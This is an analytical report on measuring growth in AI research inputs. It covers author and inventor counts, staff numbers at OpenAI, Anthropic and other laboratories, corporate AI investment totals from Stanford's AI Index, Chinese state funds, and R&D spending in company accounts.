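Suppose a country's research effort grows by 5 per cent every year for sixty years while its technology improves by 1.4 per cent every year. This record fits both the theory that research drives the technology and the theory that technology improves by 1.4 per cent a year regardless of research. Only a jump or fall in research effort could distinguish them, because progress would respond under the first theory but not the second.

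American productivity data come close to this case. Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. When they refitted the law to 100 resampled versions of the data, six gave a negative λ, which would mean that extra research slowed progress. Weak data would produce such a result even if researchers did all the work, but Erdil and colleagues think it strengthens the criticisms by Guzey and colleagues.

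The chess data passed the test, partly because testing rose and fell instead of following a smooth trend. Erdil and colleagues also fitted both versions to the first 80 per cent of the readings and used them to predict the rest. The version with inputs predicted slightly better.

Even this evidence has another explanation, because progress may also drive effort. Stockfish's developers may run more tests when the program is improving quickly and ideas seem promising. Economists deal with this problem by finding something that changes effort but has no other influence on progress. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a variable and didn't find a convincing one. The test isn't possible for the four fields in the table, since each has only one observation of progress.

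### Authors, inventors and code in the 2026 AI Index

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), part of a yearly series from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), tracks AI researchers across the whole field and classifies authors and inventors by country and education. Including inventors is useful because a count of authors misses company researchers who patent their work without publishing it.

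According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a summary of the same chapter, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country.

The fall is in yearly arrivals, so it shows little about how fast the total is growing. Suppose a country has 100,000 AI researchers and attracts 10,000 more from abroad each year. An 89 per cent fall would cut arrivals to 1,100. Immigration would then add about 1 per cent a year to the workforce instead of 10, but the workforce could still grow quickly if universities trained enough new researchers.

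Migration also distorts national counts of research labour. A researcher who stays in Toronto instead of moving to California still contributes to AI, but is not counted in the American census. If fewer people move, a series like Douglas and Verstyuk's will grow more slowly even if the world gains as many new researchers as before.

Stanford HAI also counts software. GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, hosted about 5.6 million AI projects in 2025, up from almost none in 2011, with the fastest growth after 2022. Uploads to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, have tripled since 2023. These figures include work by people who never write papers or file patents, but a project may be a student's exercise or a small tool that uses someone else's model. The GitHub count is also a running total, so its growth rate doesn't measure growth in yearly effort.

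Counts of authors, inventors and projects, including Besiroglu's author counts, all leave out company researchers who don't publish papers, file patents or release their code. The gap is probably largest for the companies that train the most advanced models.

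## Staff numbers at the leading AI companies

Staff counts include company researchers who do not appear in publication records. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that total staff at the leading AI developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found the same range for OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2024. Over two years, growth in this range would multiply a workforce by between four and nine.

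### Where the counts come from

Until recently, outsiders had to piece together staff numbers. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the leading developers were all either private companies, like OpenAI and Anthropic, or parts of larger firms.

Epoch AI's *AI companies* database gives counts of full-time, permanent staff, taken from company statements and press reports. Epoch AI warns that these sources don't all measure staff in the same way. Whitfill and Wu took their headcounts, roughly one a year, from PitchBook, a commercial database. Their series for Anthropic covers only 2022 to 2024, so they had only about three headcounts from which to calculate the company's growth rate.

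The choice between press reports and commercial databases matters most for OpenAI. The two roughly agreed until the end of 2023, but since then the press figures have been about half the database figures. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has cautioned against the higher numbers. If a database was right in 2022 but gave twice the true headcount in 2024, true growth of 1.7-fold a year would be measured as 2.4-fold. It isn't clear that PitchBook has this fault, but an error of that size would move OpenAI from below the two- to threefold range to the middle of it.

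The table gives the counts that have a public source. Epoch AI recorded OpenAI's 2016 figure. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, apparently written in late 2023, gives the figures for that year. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports Anthropic's later figures from the registration statement the company filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026, before a planned public share sale.

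| Company | Date | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2016 | 52 |
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 |
| OpenAI | late 2023 | 770 |
| Cohere | January 2023 | 150 |
| Cohere | late 2023 | 275 |
| Anthropic | start of 2023 | 85 |
| Anthropic | late 2023 | 300 |
| Anthropic | end of 2024 | about 940 |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | about 5,300 |

The figure of 5,300 employees is consistent with Anthropic's other figures. According to the blog thezvi's reading of the filing, revenue over the previous twelve months was $35 billion. Dividing that by 5,300 gives the $6.6 million per employee that the company reports.

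### Anthropic's growth rate

Anthropic's staff grew from 940 to 5,300 in 21 months, a 5.64-fold increase. This is equivalent to growing 2.7-fold per year.

| Period | Staff | Years | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 to end of 2024 | 85 to 940 | 2 | 3.3 |
| End of 2024 to September 2026 | 940 to 5,300 | 1.75 | 2.7 |
| Start of 2023 to September 2026 | 85 to 5,300 | 3.75 | 3.0 |

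IBTimes UK also reports that Anthropic's headcount rose by about 170 per cent, again 2.7-fold, in the year to September 2026. This implies that it had about 1,960 staff in September 2025 and had grown at nearly the same rate in the nine months before then. Anthropic has therefore grown at a steady rate since the end of 2024, and more slowly than in the two years before.

Growth rates measured over short intervals are much less stable. For example, a two-month uncertainty about the date of one press report's headcount figure can make Anthropic's slowdown look mild or sharp. If Anthropic reached 300 employees at the end of December 2023, its staff grew 3.5-fold that year and 3.1-fold the next. If it reached 300 at the end of October, its staff grew at an annual rate of 4.5-fold before that date and 2.7-fold after it.

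OpenAI's growth rate depends even more on the starting point. Its staff grew by a little under 40 per cent a year between 2016 and February 2023, then about 2.4-fold a year for the rest of 2023. The estimates of two- to threefold growth all start in 2022 or later, so they describe the boom that followed the release of ChatGPT and are a poor guide to OpenAI's earlier years.

Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September 2026 but, assuming steady growth, used only about 3,400 staff-years of labour in the preceding twelve months. Under that assumption, staff-years and headcount grow at the same rate, so either can be used to measure growth. But dividing a year's spending by year-end headcount understates spending per staff-year.

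### From total staff to researchers

Most of these counts include all employees. PitchBook doesn't separate researchers and engineers from operations and product staff, and Whitfill and Wu assume that the ratio between the two groups stayed constant. If it did, total staff and research staff grew at the same rate.

The assumption looks weak for the period after their data end. Reuters reported in September 2025 that Anthropic planned to triple its international workforce that year and expand its applied AI team fivefold to meet demand from customers abroad (*Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US*, 2025). Epoch AI, in an analysis of job postings at the leading laboratories, likewise found an increase concentrated in technical roles that help clients deploy AI. People in such jobs mostly do work for customers rather than research.

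Anthropic's total illustrates how much a change in the research share of staff could matter. If researchers and research engineers made up half of the staff at the end of 2024 and a third in September 2026, their number would have risen from 470 to about 1,770. That is 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for all staff. If their share had fallen to a quarter, the rate would be 1.8-fold. These shares are invented, and the research share may equally have stayed the same if the company hired researchers as fast as sales staff.

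Job titles don't reliably show who does research at these companies, because engineers do much of it. For example, an engineer who makes a training run use its chips more efficiently has improved the technology. Counting only people called researchers would miss that work, while counting all engineers would include people who build billing systems.

Excluding contractors causes a different error. Epoch AI leaves out part-time workers who produce data for training models, for example, so a company that brought this work in-house would appear to grow without doing any extra research. Companies also differ in which work they do themselves. Epoch AI found 21 openings at OpenAI related to designing its own chips and none at Anthropic, which had no such project. Anthropic's chip suppliers employ the people who do the equivalent work.

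AI has recently been doing some of the work at these companies, and headcounts don't include it. Anthropic valued its internal use of Claude at the prices it charges customers. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that this value first exceeded the company's monthly staff costs, excluding pay in shares, in April 2026. The value rose more than 250-fold between January and September. However, customer prices may be well above what the computing costs Anthropic, and the total includes use by sales and operations teams. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no research labour before 2025. They consider this assumption safe up to 2023 and borderline for 2024, but it would not be reasonable for 2026.

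### Research teams inside larger companies

Google and Meta do AI research within much larger businesses, so their total staff numbers don't show how many people work on AI. For such companies, Epoch AI counts staff in the main AI division where there is one, such as Google DeepMind. DeepMind's count isn't comparable with OpenAI's, because Google may employ DeepMind's supporting lawyers, recruiters and salespeople in other parts of the company. The count also excludes Google employees who work on AI outside DeepMind.

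Reorganisations also make trends in staff numbers unreliable. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, in 2023. A series that tracks DeepMind's staff across the merger will show a jump even if nobody new joined either team.

These gaps probably bias the overall growth rate upwards, because the best-documented companies are also the fastest-growing. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that staff numbers grow 2.4-fold a year at Anthropic, 2-fold at OpenAI and 1.4-fold at DeepMind. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* still listed OpenAI and Anthropic as much smaller than DeepMind. If a company of 2,000 people grows 1.4-fold while one of 1,000 grows 2.4-fold, their combined staff grows 1.7-fold.

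### Growth from a small base

A company can expand its staff by hiring from other AI companies, which adds no one to the field. Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), previously co-led a similar team at OpenAI, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). These moves increased Anthropic's research effort and reduced OpenAI's.

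Averaging companies' growth rates can overstate the growth in total staff when people move between companies. If 20 people leave a laboratory of 2,000 for one of 100, the first shrinks by 1 per cent and the second grows by 20 per cent. The average growth rate is 9.5 per cent, although the total hasn't changed. Calculating growth from the combined staff total avoids this error, provided that the total includes the companies people leave as well as the ones they join.

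Staff growth rates for 2023 depend heavily on the baseline used. Anthropic's staff grew 3.5-fold that year, OpenAI's 2.1-fold and Cohere's 1.8-fold, while their combined staff grew 2.2-fold, from 610 to 1,345. Even the combined growth includes people who moved from universities or Google.

Other recruits are new to AI companies. Anthropic hired its chief technology officer from the payments company Stripe and its head of information security from Netflix. Such hires add to the field's staff without adding much research talent, at least at first. The number of experienced researchers in the field must therefore have grown more slowly than staff at the companies that were recruiting hardest. Field-wide counts of authors, though flawed, are a better measure of that number than company staff counts.

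### Ability and pay

Whitfill and Wu treat all workers as alike and list this among the limits of their analysis. The average recruit to a company of 5,000 may be less able than the people who joined when it had 85. If the staff Anthropic has added since 2024 were on average half as productive as the 940 already there, its effective workforce grew about 2-fold a year rather than 2.7-fold. Later recruits could also be more able, because a company that has become famous and rich can attract senior people who would once have turned it down.

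Pay might indicate which is true, as the effective-researcher method assumes, but pay at these companies is hard to interpret. In its filing, Anthropic reported $23.7 billion in share awards that it had not yet recorded as an expense and expected to record over an average of about 2.1 years. That is roughly $11 billion a year, or about $2 million for each of its 5,300 employees. Dividing by the graduate income used for chip firms, about $129,000 in 2025, would count the average employee as about 16 effective researchers on share awards alone, while a headcount would count them as one. Part of the difference is due to ability, and part to several rich companies competing for a small pool of people.

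A wage index for AI specialists would distinguish higher pay for the same skills from a more skilled workforce better than a graduate wage can. Where they lack company accounts, Whitfill and Wu approximate such an index by estimating pay for scientists at a fixed grade from job advertisements and salary websites. For DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, they divide the total staff bill by headcount. That average can't make the distinction, because it also rises when a company hires more senior people. It also depends on an accurate headcount. If the count is double the true figure, the estimated wage is half its true value, even though the staff bill is correct.

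### What a breakdown by role would settle

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish staff numbers split by seniority and by role (researcher or engineer). Two breakdowns a year or more apart would let analysts measure the ratio instead of assuming it is constant. The seniority figures would give some indication of ability by showing whether a company was growing by hiring beginners or experienced people. To bring estimates closer to actual research effort, companies would also have to report how their engineers divide their time between research and products.

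Job advertisements are the nearest public substitute for staff numbers. According to its *Leading AI companies* page, Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. But advertisements show the roles a company wants to fill, and a team with 20 openings may be large or may have almost no staff yet. Estimating staff numbers from them would require knowing how many openings each company filled and how many people left.

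Even a complete breakdown of staff by role wouldn't show how fast the whole field was growing. Measuring that would require knowing each recruit's previous employer, so that a researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic was counted only once.

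## Corporate AI investment in Stanford's AI Index

The most quoted figure on AI spending is the yearly total for corporate AI investment in Stanford's AI Index. Stanford HAI put it at $581.69 billion in 2025, up 130 per cent on 2024 and about forty times the 2013 figure. The total adds up the value of deals in which someone bought shares in an AI company or lent it money. It is an imperfect measure of research inputs because money can change hands, as researchers can change employers, without adding to the field's research. Growth rates in this section are ordinary yearly percentages.

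### How Quid builds the total

The figures come from Quid, a data analytics company with a database of more than 8 million company profiles. According to Stanford HAI's method notes, Quid takes its deals from Capital IQ, a company finance database, and fills the gaps from Crunchbase, which covers young start-ups better. It then searches company descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning", and adds up the deals of the companies that match.

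The search terms determine what counts as an AI company. The total can include an accounting software firm that describes its product as AI, and may leave out a firm that uses a lot of machine learning but doesn't mention it.

The total has four parts:

- **Private investment:** a company sells newly issued shares or debt to selected investors.
- **Public offerings:** a company sells shares or other securities to the public.
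- **Minority stakes:** a buyer acquires less than half of the existing ownership of a company.
- **Mergers and acquisitions:** a buyer acquires more than half of the existing ownership.

Private investment puts new money into the company. Payments for minority stakes and acquisitions go to the existing owners.

The private series covers only companies that have received more than $1.5 million in total funding. Stanford HAI's chapter counts that funding from 2013, while the method notes count it from 2015. Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026), which republishes the series, describes the threshold as applying to each investment. A company that raised $1 million in 2019 and another $1 million in 2021 would pass a threshold on total funding but not one on single investments.

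The threshold has little effect on the dollar total. If it excluded 5,000 deals of $1.5 million each in 2025, including them would have added $7.5 billion, or about 2 per cent of private investment. It has more effect on counts of companies, because most start-ups are small.

Deals of unknown size leave a larger gap. Quid recorded 5,505 private investments in 2025 but had no amount for 324 of them. Stanford HAI's average deal of $66.5 million equals the private total divided by the other 5,181, so the total includes nothing for the 324. If they were of average size, they would add about $22 billion, or 6 per cent. They were probably smaller, since large rounds attract publicity.

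Quid also limits its maps of companies to the 7,000 most relevant search results. This limit does not seem to apply to the investment totals, because the index counts 8,909 newly funded companies in the United States alone since 2013.

### Growth depends on the starting year

Corporate AI investment rose from $14.57 billion in 2013 to $360.73 billion in 2021. It fell to $253.25 billion in 2022 and $201 billion in 2023, then rose to $253.02 billion in 2024 and more than doubled in 2025.

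| Period | Investment, billions of dollars | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2025 | 14.57 to 581.69 | 36% |
| 2013 to 2024 | 14.57 to 253.02 | 30% |
| 2013 to 2021 | 14.57 to 360.73 | 49% |
| 2021 to 2025 | 360.73 to 581.69 | 13% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 201 to 581.69 | 70% |

Corporate AI investment grew 13 per cent a year from its 2021 peak to 2025, and 70 per cent a year from its 2023 low. Both rates are correct, so whether growth looks modest or explosive depends on the starting year.

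The twelve-year rate is the most reliable. Fitting a constant growth rate to all thirteen yearly totals gives 35 per cent a year, close to the 36 per cent calculated from the first and last totals alone. However, ending the period a year earlier lowers the rate calculated from the first and last totals to 30 per cent.

### Why investment fell after 2021

The total fell by 44 per cent between 2021 and 2023. Acquisitions accounted for $93 billion of the $160 billion drop, and private investment for $41 billion. Our World in Data notes that interest rates and investor sentiment can move the series for reasons unrelated to AI. Central banks raised interest rates steeply in 2022 and 2023, which made borrowing for acquisitions more expensive and investors less willing to wait years for a start-up's profits.

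The number of newly funded AI companies recovered sooner than the dollar total. It fell from 1,876 in 2021 to 1,601 in 2022, then rose to 1,891 in 2023, according to AI Index counts reprinted in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG. The dollar total in 2023 was little more than half its 2021 level.

Research may not have shrunk when investment fell, because companies spend the money they raise over several years. For example, a start-up could raise $9 billion in 2021 and nothing in the next two years, and spend $3 billion in each of the three years. Investment in the start-up would fall to zero in 2022, while its spending would stay level.

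The last column of the table below applies this idea to the private series, on the assumption that companies spend a third of each round in the year they raise it and a third in each of the next two years.

| Year | Total | Mergers and acquisitions | Private investment | Private investment, spread over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 360.73 | 175.36 | 145.40 | 92 |
| 2022 | 253.25 | 121.39 | 113.01 | 111 |
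| 2023 | 201.00 | 82.26 | 104.34 | 121 |
| 2024 | 253.02 | 92.19 | 151.48 | 123 |
| 2025 | 581.69 | 214.44 | 344.66 | 200 |

(Billions of dollars.)

Private investment fell by 28 per cent between 2021 and 2023, but on this assumption the spending it paid for rose by 31 per cent. From 2023 to 2025, private investment grew by 82 per cent a year, while that spending grew by 29 per cent a year.

Three years is a guess, and the companies with the largest computing bills may spend their money much faster. OpenAI and Anthropic both more than doubled their workforces during 2023, which also suggests that research didn't shrink.

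### What the deals pay for

The AI Index counts the whole price when one company buys another, but only the amount raised when a company raises money. CoreWeave, which runs data centres for AI, raised $1.5 billion when it listed its shares in March 2025 at a valuation of $23 billion, so the listing added $1.5 billion to the year's total. If another company had bought CoreWeave for $23 billion instead, the purchase would have added the full $23 billion, none of which would have gone to CoreWeave itself.

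Acquisitions therefore make the total rise and fall with the stock market value of AI companies. They made up 49 per cent of the total in 2021 and 37 per cent in 2025. Private investment grew 24 per cent a year over those four years and acquisitions grew 5 per cent a year, so acquisitions, the part of the total least related to research, account for much of its weak growth since 2021.

The total can also count the same money twice when a company that has raised investment acquires another. If a company raises $10 billion and uses $4 billion of it to buy a smaller AI firm, the total rises by $14 billion, though investors put in only $10 billion. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025 and agreed in May to buy io, a hardware start-up, for $6.5 billion.

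Some deals that move research effort may be missing from the data. In July 2025 Google hired key staff from Windsurf, a start-up that makes AI coding tools, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion for a licence to some of its technology. A licence fee is not a purchase of shares, so the deal fits none of Quid's four categories, although it gave Google much of what buying the company would have.

Quid's definition of private investment also includes newly issued debt. A company that borrows $2 billion to pay off an older $2 billion loan has no more money for research than before, but the new loan would still count as investment.

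Even new investment in AI companies pays for much besides research. Of the $344.66 billion in private investment in 2025, $143.2 billion went to a category that combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance. Data management and processing received $31.6 billion, the "internet of things" (everyday devices connected to networks) $14.6 billion and healthcare $11.8 billion. Most companies in these three categories probably apply AI rather than develop it. Within the largest category, the published figures don't separate laboratories that train models from firms that rent out chips.

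On the other hand, the series leaves out what large technology companies spend internally on research and data centres. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) estimates that major American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, which is more than all private AI investment worldwide. Adding the two figures would count some spending twice, because AI companies use part of the money they raise to rent the same data centres.

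Our World in Data says the series excludes publicly traded companies altogether, but that seems too strict, because Quid's notes list public companies among those it covers and the series includes public offerings. A takeover of a listed AI company would probably count. Under either description, the series excludes research that Google or Microsoft pays for out of its own revenue.

### A few very large deals

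The number of newly funded AI companies rose by 71 per cent in 2025, to 3,499, but a few large deals accounted for most of the money. Quid recorded 28 private investments of more than $1 billion, up from 15 in 2024. The 28 deals made up 0.5 per cent of all deals in 2025.

OpenAI's $40 billion round was 12 per cent of private investment in 2025. Without it, private investment would have doubled instead of rising 128 per cent, and total corporate investment would have grown 114 per cent instead of 130. Anthropic's $13 billion round was the second largest on Stanford HAI's list of the year's main events.

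Deals in 2026 have been larger still. *AI Quarterly Report Q1 2026* (2026), by the American law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that venture capital funding in the first quarter was about seven times what it was a year earlier, mainly because OpenAI raised $122 billion. The value of mergers and acquisitions was about 26 times as large, mainly because of a $250 billion deal involving the rocket company SpaceX. Those two deals add up to $372 billion, or 64 per cent of the AI Index total for all of 2025.

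If Quid counts both the $250 billion acquisition and the $122 billion OpenAI raised, its 2026 figure will probably be much higher again. But the acquisition price doesn't itself fund research, and OpenAI may take years to spend its money. A growth rate that includes 2026 could therefore be far higher than the growth of research.

### Private investment by country

The United States received $285.88 billion of private AI investment in 2025, 83 per cent of the worldwide private total of $344.66 billion. The $581.69 billion total covers all four kinds of deal worldwide, so dividing the American figure by it would understate the American share of private investment, giving 49 per cent.

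| Place | Private AI investment, 2025 | Rise on 2024 | Newly funded companies, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.88bn | 160% | 1,953 |
| Europe | $20.92bn | 7% | 639 |
| China | $12.41bn | 32% | 161 |
| World | $344.66bn | 128% | 3,499 |

The United States received 73 per cent of investment in 2024 and accounted for 91 per cent of the worldwide increase in 2025. Investment in the rest of the world rose by about 41 per cent. California alone received $218 billion, or 63 per cent of the world total, so the worldwide growth rate mostly reflects investment in a group of companies in one state.

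Stanford HAI reports that American private AI investment was 23 times China's in 2025. Since 2013, investors have put $757.3 billion into American companies and $131.8 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of less than six.

Investment by country is also a poor guide to where research takes place. A Californian company can spend the money it raises on researchers in London or Zurich, and investors in one country often fund companies in another.

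### Chinese state guidance funds

The comparison with China leaves out much of the Chinese government's money. Guidance funds are investment funds that Chinese national and local governments set up to earn a return and support strategic industries. Stanford HAI estimates that they invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. The $184 billion is more than all the private investment in Chinese AI companies that Quid recorded between 2013 and 2025.

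The estimate draws on *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers combined two commercial databases of Chinese investment deals with company registration records and found 1,863 government funds. They found that 73 per cent of the money passed through other investment funds before it reached a company that makes or sells anything. They followed these chains of ownership through up to four layers, until they could trace more than 90 per cent of the investments to particular firms.

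Their own figures give a somewhat different total for AI. They put AI companies' share at 23 per cent, which would be about $210 billion of the $912 billion. Part of the difference might come from money that the researchers could not trace to a firm. If the 23 per cent applies only to a traced 90 per cent of the money, the total for AI is about $189 billion, close to Stanford HAI's figure.

The two sources also give different dates for the $912 billion. Beraja and colleagues say the funds invested it in the decade before mid-2023, although their records go back to 2000. If the $184 billion was spread evenly over ten years, it came to about $18 billion a year. Adding that amount to China's private investment in 2025 would reduce the American lead from 23-fold to about ninefold.

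There are three reasons not to treat that as a corrected comparison. First, the sources define an AI company differently. Beraja and colleagues identified 1.4 million AI firms in China's official company register. They found 4,115 AI firms with investment from both government and private funds, more than twice the 1,766 newly funded Chinese AI companies that Quid counted between 2013 and 2025. Many of the extra firms probably do little AI research.

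Quid's figures may also already include some of the government money. Stanford HAI's chapter says that the private investment figures do not account for government-backed funding, but Quid's method notes list governments among the investors it covers. When a state fund invests through a private one, a database that records only the direct investor would count the money as private.

The last reason is timing. Governments set up an average of 238 local funds a year between 2013 and 2018, but only 115 a year after 2019, so annual investment may have been well below $18 billion by the end of the period. It may have risen again more recently. In March 2025 China announced a $138 billion state fund for AI and other advanced technologies, too late to be included in the estimate.

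A total for a whole decade is of little use for measuring the growth of research inputs, because it does not show how fast annual spending rose. The guidance funds also influence the private investment figures. According to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a policy brief on the study, 71 per cent of AI firms with both government and private funding received the government money first. If private investors follow the state's choices, a cut in state funding could reduce private investment too.

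Stanford HAI estimates that the United States government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, equal to 7 per cent of American private AI investment in 2025 alone.

### Adjusting for inflation

Stanford HAI reports its totals in nominal dollars, and Our World in Data converts them to 2021 dollars using the US consumer price index. Consumer prices rose by about 19 per cent between 2021 and 2025, so the 2025 total of $581.69 billion is worth roughly $490 billion in 2021 dollars. Adjusting for inflation lowers annual growth over those four years from 13 per cent to about 8 per cent.

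Our World in Data says it would have preferred an index of the prices of what AI investment buys, but no such index exists. The consumer price index measures what else the money could have bought. It is a sensible way to describe how much investors gave up to fund AI, but it doesn't show how much labour or computing the money paid for.

The choice of deflator can greatly change the growth rate. If AI companies spent all the money on staff whose pay rose 3.3 per cent a year (the assumption used earlier for chip firms), the amount of labour they could buy grew about 9 per cent a year between 2021 and 2025. If they spent it all on computing that became a fifth cheaper each year, the amount of computing they could buy grew about 41 per cent a year. Companies buy both, so the true figure depends on how they divide their budgets, which the deal data do not include.

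### Revisions between editions

The AI Index's totals for past years also change between editions. Some of the totals Quartz reported when the 2023 edition came out are far lower than the 2026 edition's totals for the same years.

| Year | 2023 edition | 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $79.6bn | $79.62bn | none |
| 2021 | $276.1bn | $360.73bn | +31% |
| 2022 | $189.6bn | $253.25bn | +34% |

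The 2023 and 2026 editions both show corporate AI investment falling by about 30 per cent from 2021 to 2022, because the later edition raised both years' figures by similar proportions. Growth over longer periods differs much more between the editions. From 2018 to 2021, it was 51 per cent a year in the earlier edition and 65 per cent in the later one.

The reason for the revision is unclear. Deals discovered late could explain part of it, as could companies that later began to describe themselves as AI firms, which brought their earlier deals into the search. But this relabelling should also have raised the 2018 figure, which didn't change. Quid may have recalculated only the recent years, in which case the series combines two methods and overstates growth between 2018 and 2021.

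Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence* (2025) is the obvious second source to help settle this, but it is too narrow. Its figures for 2015 to 2024 come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. They cover only certain private transactions and probably underestimate the total, so a gap between the two series might only reflect differences in what they include.

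Future editions may also revise the 2025 total. If Quid raised it by 31 per cent, as it did the 2021 figure, and did not revise the 2021 figure again, growth from 2021 to 2025 would be 20 per cent a year instead of 13.

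## Research spending in company accounts and official surveys

Company accounts record what a firm spends in a year, whereas Stanford's investment totals record what it raises. The two differ greatly for Anthropic. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion by 30 September 2026 and still held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Customers' payments covered nearly all its running costs that year, so most of the investors' money had not yet been spent on research. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced 956 million new shares at $83 each, which would raise about $79 billion before fees, more than twice what the company spent in the first nine months of the year.

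In company accounts, research and development expense is the closest measure of research effort. Outsiders had to rely on scattered press reports for OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures until 2026, when OpenAI's accounts leaked and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public.

### What accountants count as research

American accounting rules generally require companies to expense research in the year they do the work. If a training run ends in December, its whole cost counts against that year's results, even if the model earns money for years afterwards. This helps anyone measuring inputs, because the expense appears in the same year as the work.

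Most of a company's reported research expense is pay and computing. Pay includes share awards, which the company values when it grants them and expenses over the years an employee must work to earn them. If the share price doubles, granting the same number of shares to the next recruit costs twice as much. Research expense can therefore rise with the company's value while the amount of research stays the same.

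Companies can also record the expense of share awards in a later year than the work they reward. At many private companies, employees don't fully own their shares until the company goes public. The company records little or nothing for those awards before it goes public, and a large sum when it does. If any of Anthropic's awards work this way, its expenses for the last quarter of 2026 will include pay for work done in earlier years.

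Accounting for computing depends on whether a company rents or buys it. A company that rents computing records the expense as the provider supplies it. A company that buys chips spreads the cost over their working lives, so $1 billion of chips that last five years add $200 million a year to its expenses, divided between research and other uses. Some long leases count as purchases, and companies record the interest on them outside research expenses. If one company rents machines from a cloud provider and another buys identical ones, they could report different research expenses, because the rent includes the provider's own interest and profit.

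The research and development line in company accounts includes part of the overheads, such as rent for researchers' offices. It excludes the costs of serving customers, selling and general administration.

### OpenAI's leaked accounts

The journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's accounts, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, describes the 2025 statement as audited but treats it as reported rather than filed, because it did not reach the public through the US securities regulator.

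Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that OpenAI's research expense rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025. It grew 2.5-fold in a year, which is a doubling about every nine months. Nvidia spent slightly less on research, $18.5 billion, in its financial year to January 2026.

The table compares OpenAI's research spending with its other costs. The totals are revenue plus operating loss, and the "other" row is the total minus the three published lines.

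| Cost, billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 2.5 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 2.8 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 5.2 |
| Other | 0.91 | 1.58 | 1.7 |
| Total | 12.48 | 33.99 | 2.7 |

Research's share of total costs fell from 63 to 56 per cent, so using total spending to estimate the growth of research spending would slightly overstate it. The total matches the $34 billion that Stan (2026) reports from the Financial Times in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

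Reports of the leak agree on OpenAI's operating figures but not on its net loss for 2025, which Jacobs puts at nearly $39 billion and capefearadvisors at $60.4 billion. The disagreement doesn't affect the research figures, since net loss also includes large changes in the estimated value of OpenAI's financing. The operating figures are also consistent with each other. Capefearadvisors reports that Microsoft received about 81 per cent of OpenAI's cost of revenue, or $6.1 billion. Adding the $10.59 billion of research expense that also went to Microsoft gives $16.7 billion, or 49 per cent of all costs, which matches capefearadvisors' description of Microsoft's share as close to half.

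The payments to Microsoft, presumably almost all for computing, made up 55 per cent of OpenAI's research expense in 2025. Computing's total share was probably larger, because the remaining $8.59 billion includes whatever OpenAI paid its other suppliers as well as staff pay.

Microsoft is also a large shareholder in OpenAI, so it may charge OpenAI something other than the market price. If Microsoft sold computing at a 20 per cent discount, its $10.59 billion would represent about $13.2 billion of computing at market prices. A constant discount would not affect the growth rate, but a discount that shrank between 2024 and 2025 would make research appear to grow faster than it did.

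### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, covers the period to the end of June. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, adds results for the third quarter. The prospectus is a more reliable source than a leak because a company that sells shares to the public is legally liable for what it files, although results for part of a year are usually unaudited.

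The most detailed public figures are for computing, but Anthropic reports its computing spending as a single total that covers research, customers and everything else. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) puts that total at $7.33 billion of the company's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, about three times the 2024 computing figure. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* gives almost $9 billion for the first half of 2026.

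The next table breaks these totals into shorter periods. Most entries are differences between reported totals, calculated using the third-quarter results in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

| Period | Revenue, $bn | Operating expenses, $bn | Computing and infrastructure, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
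| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
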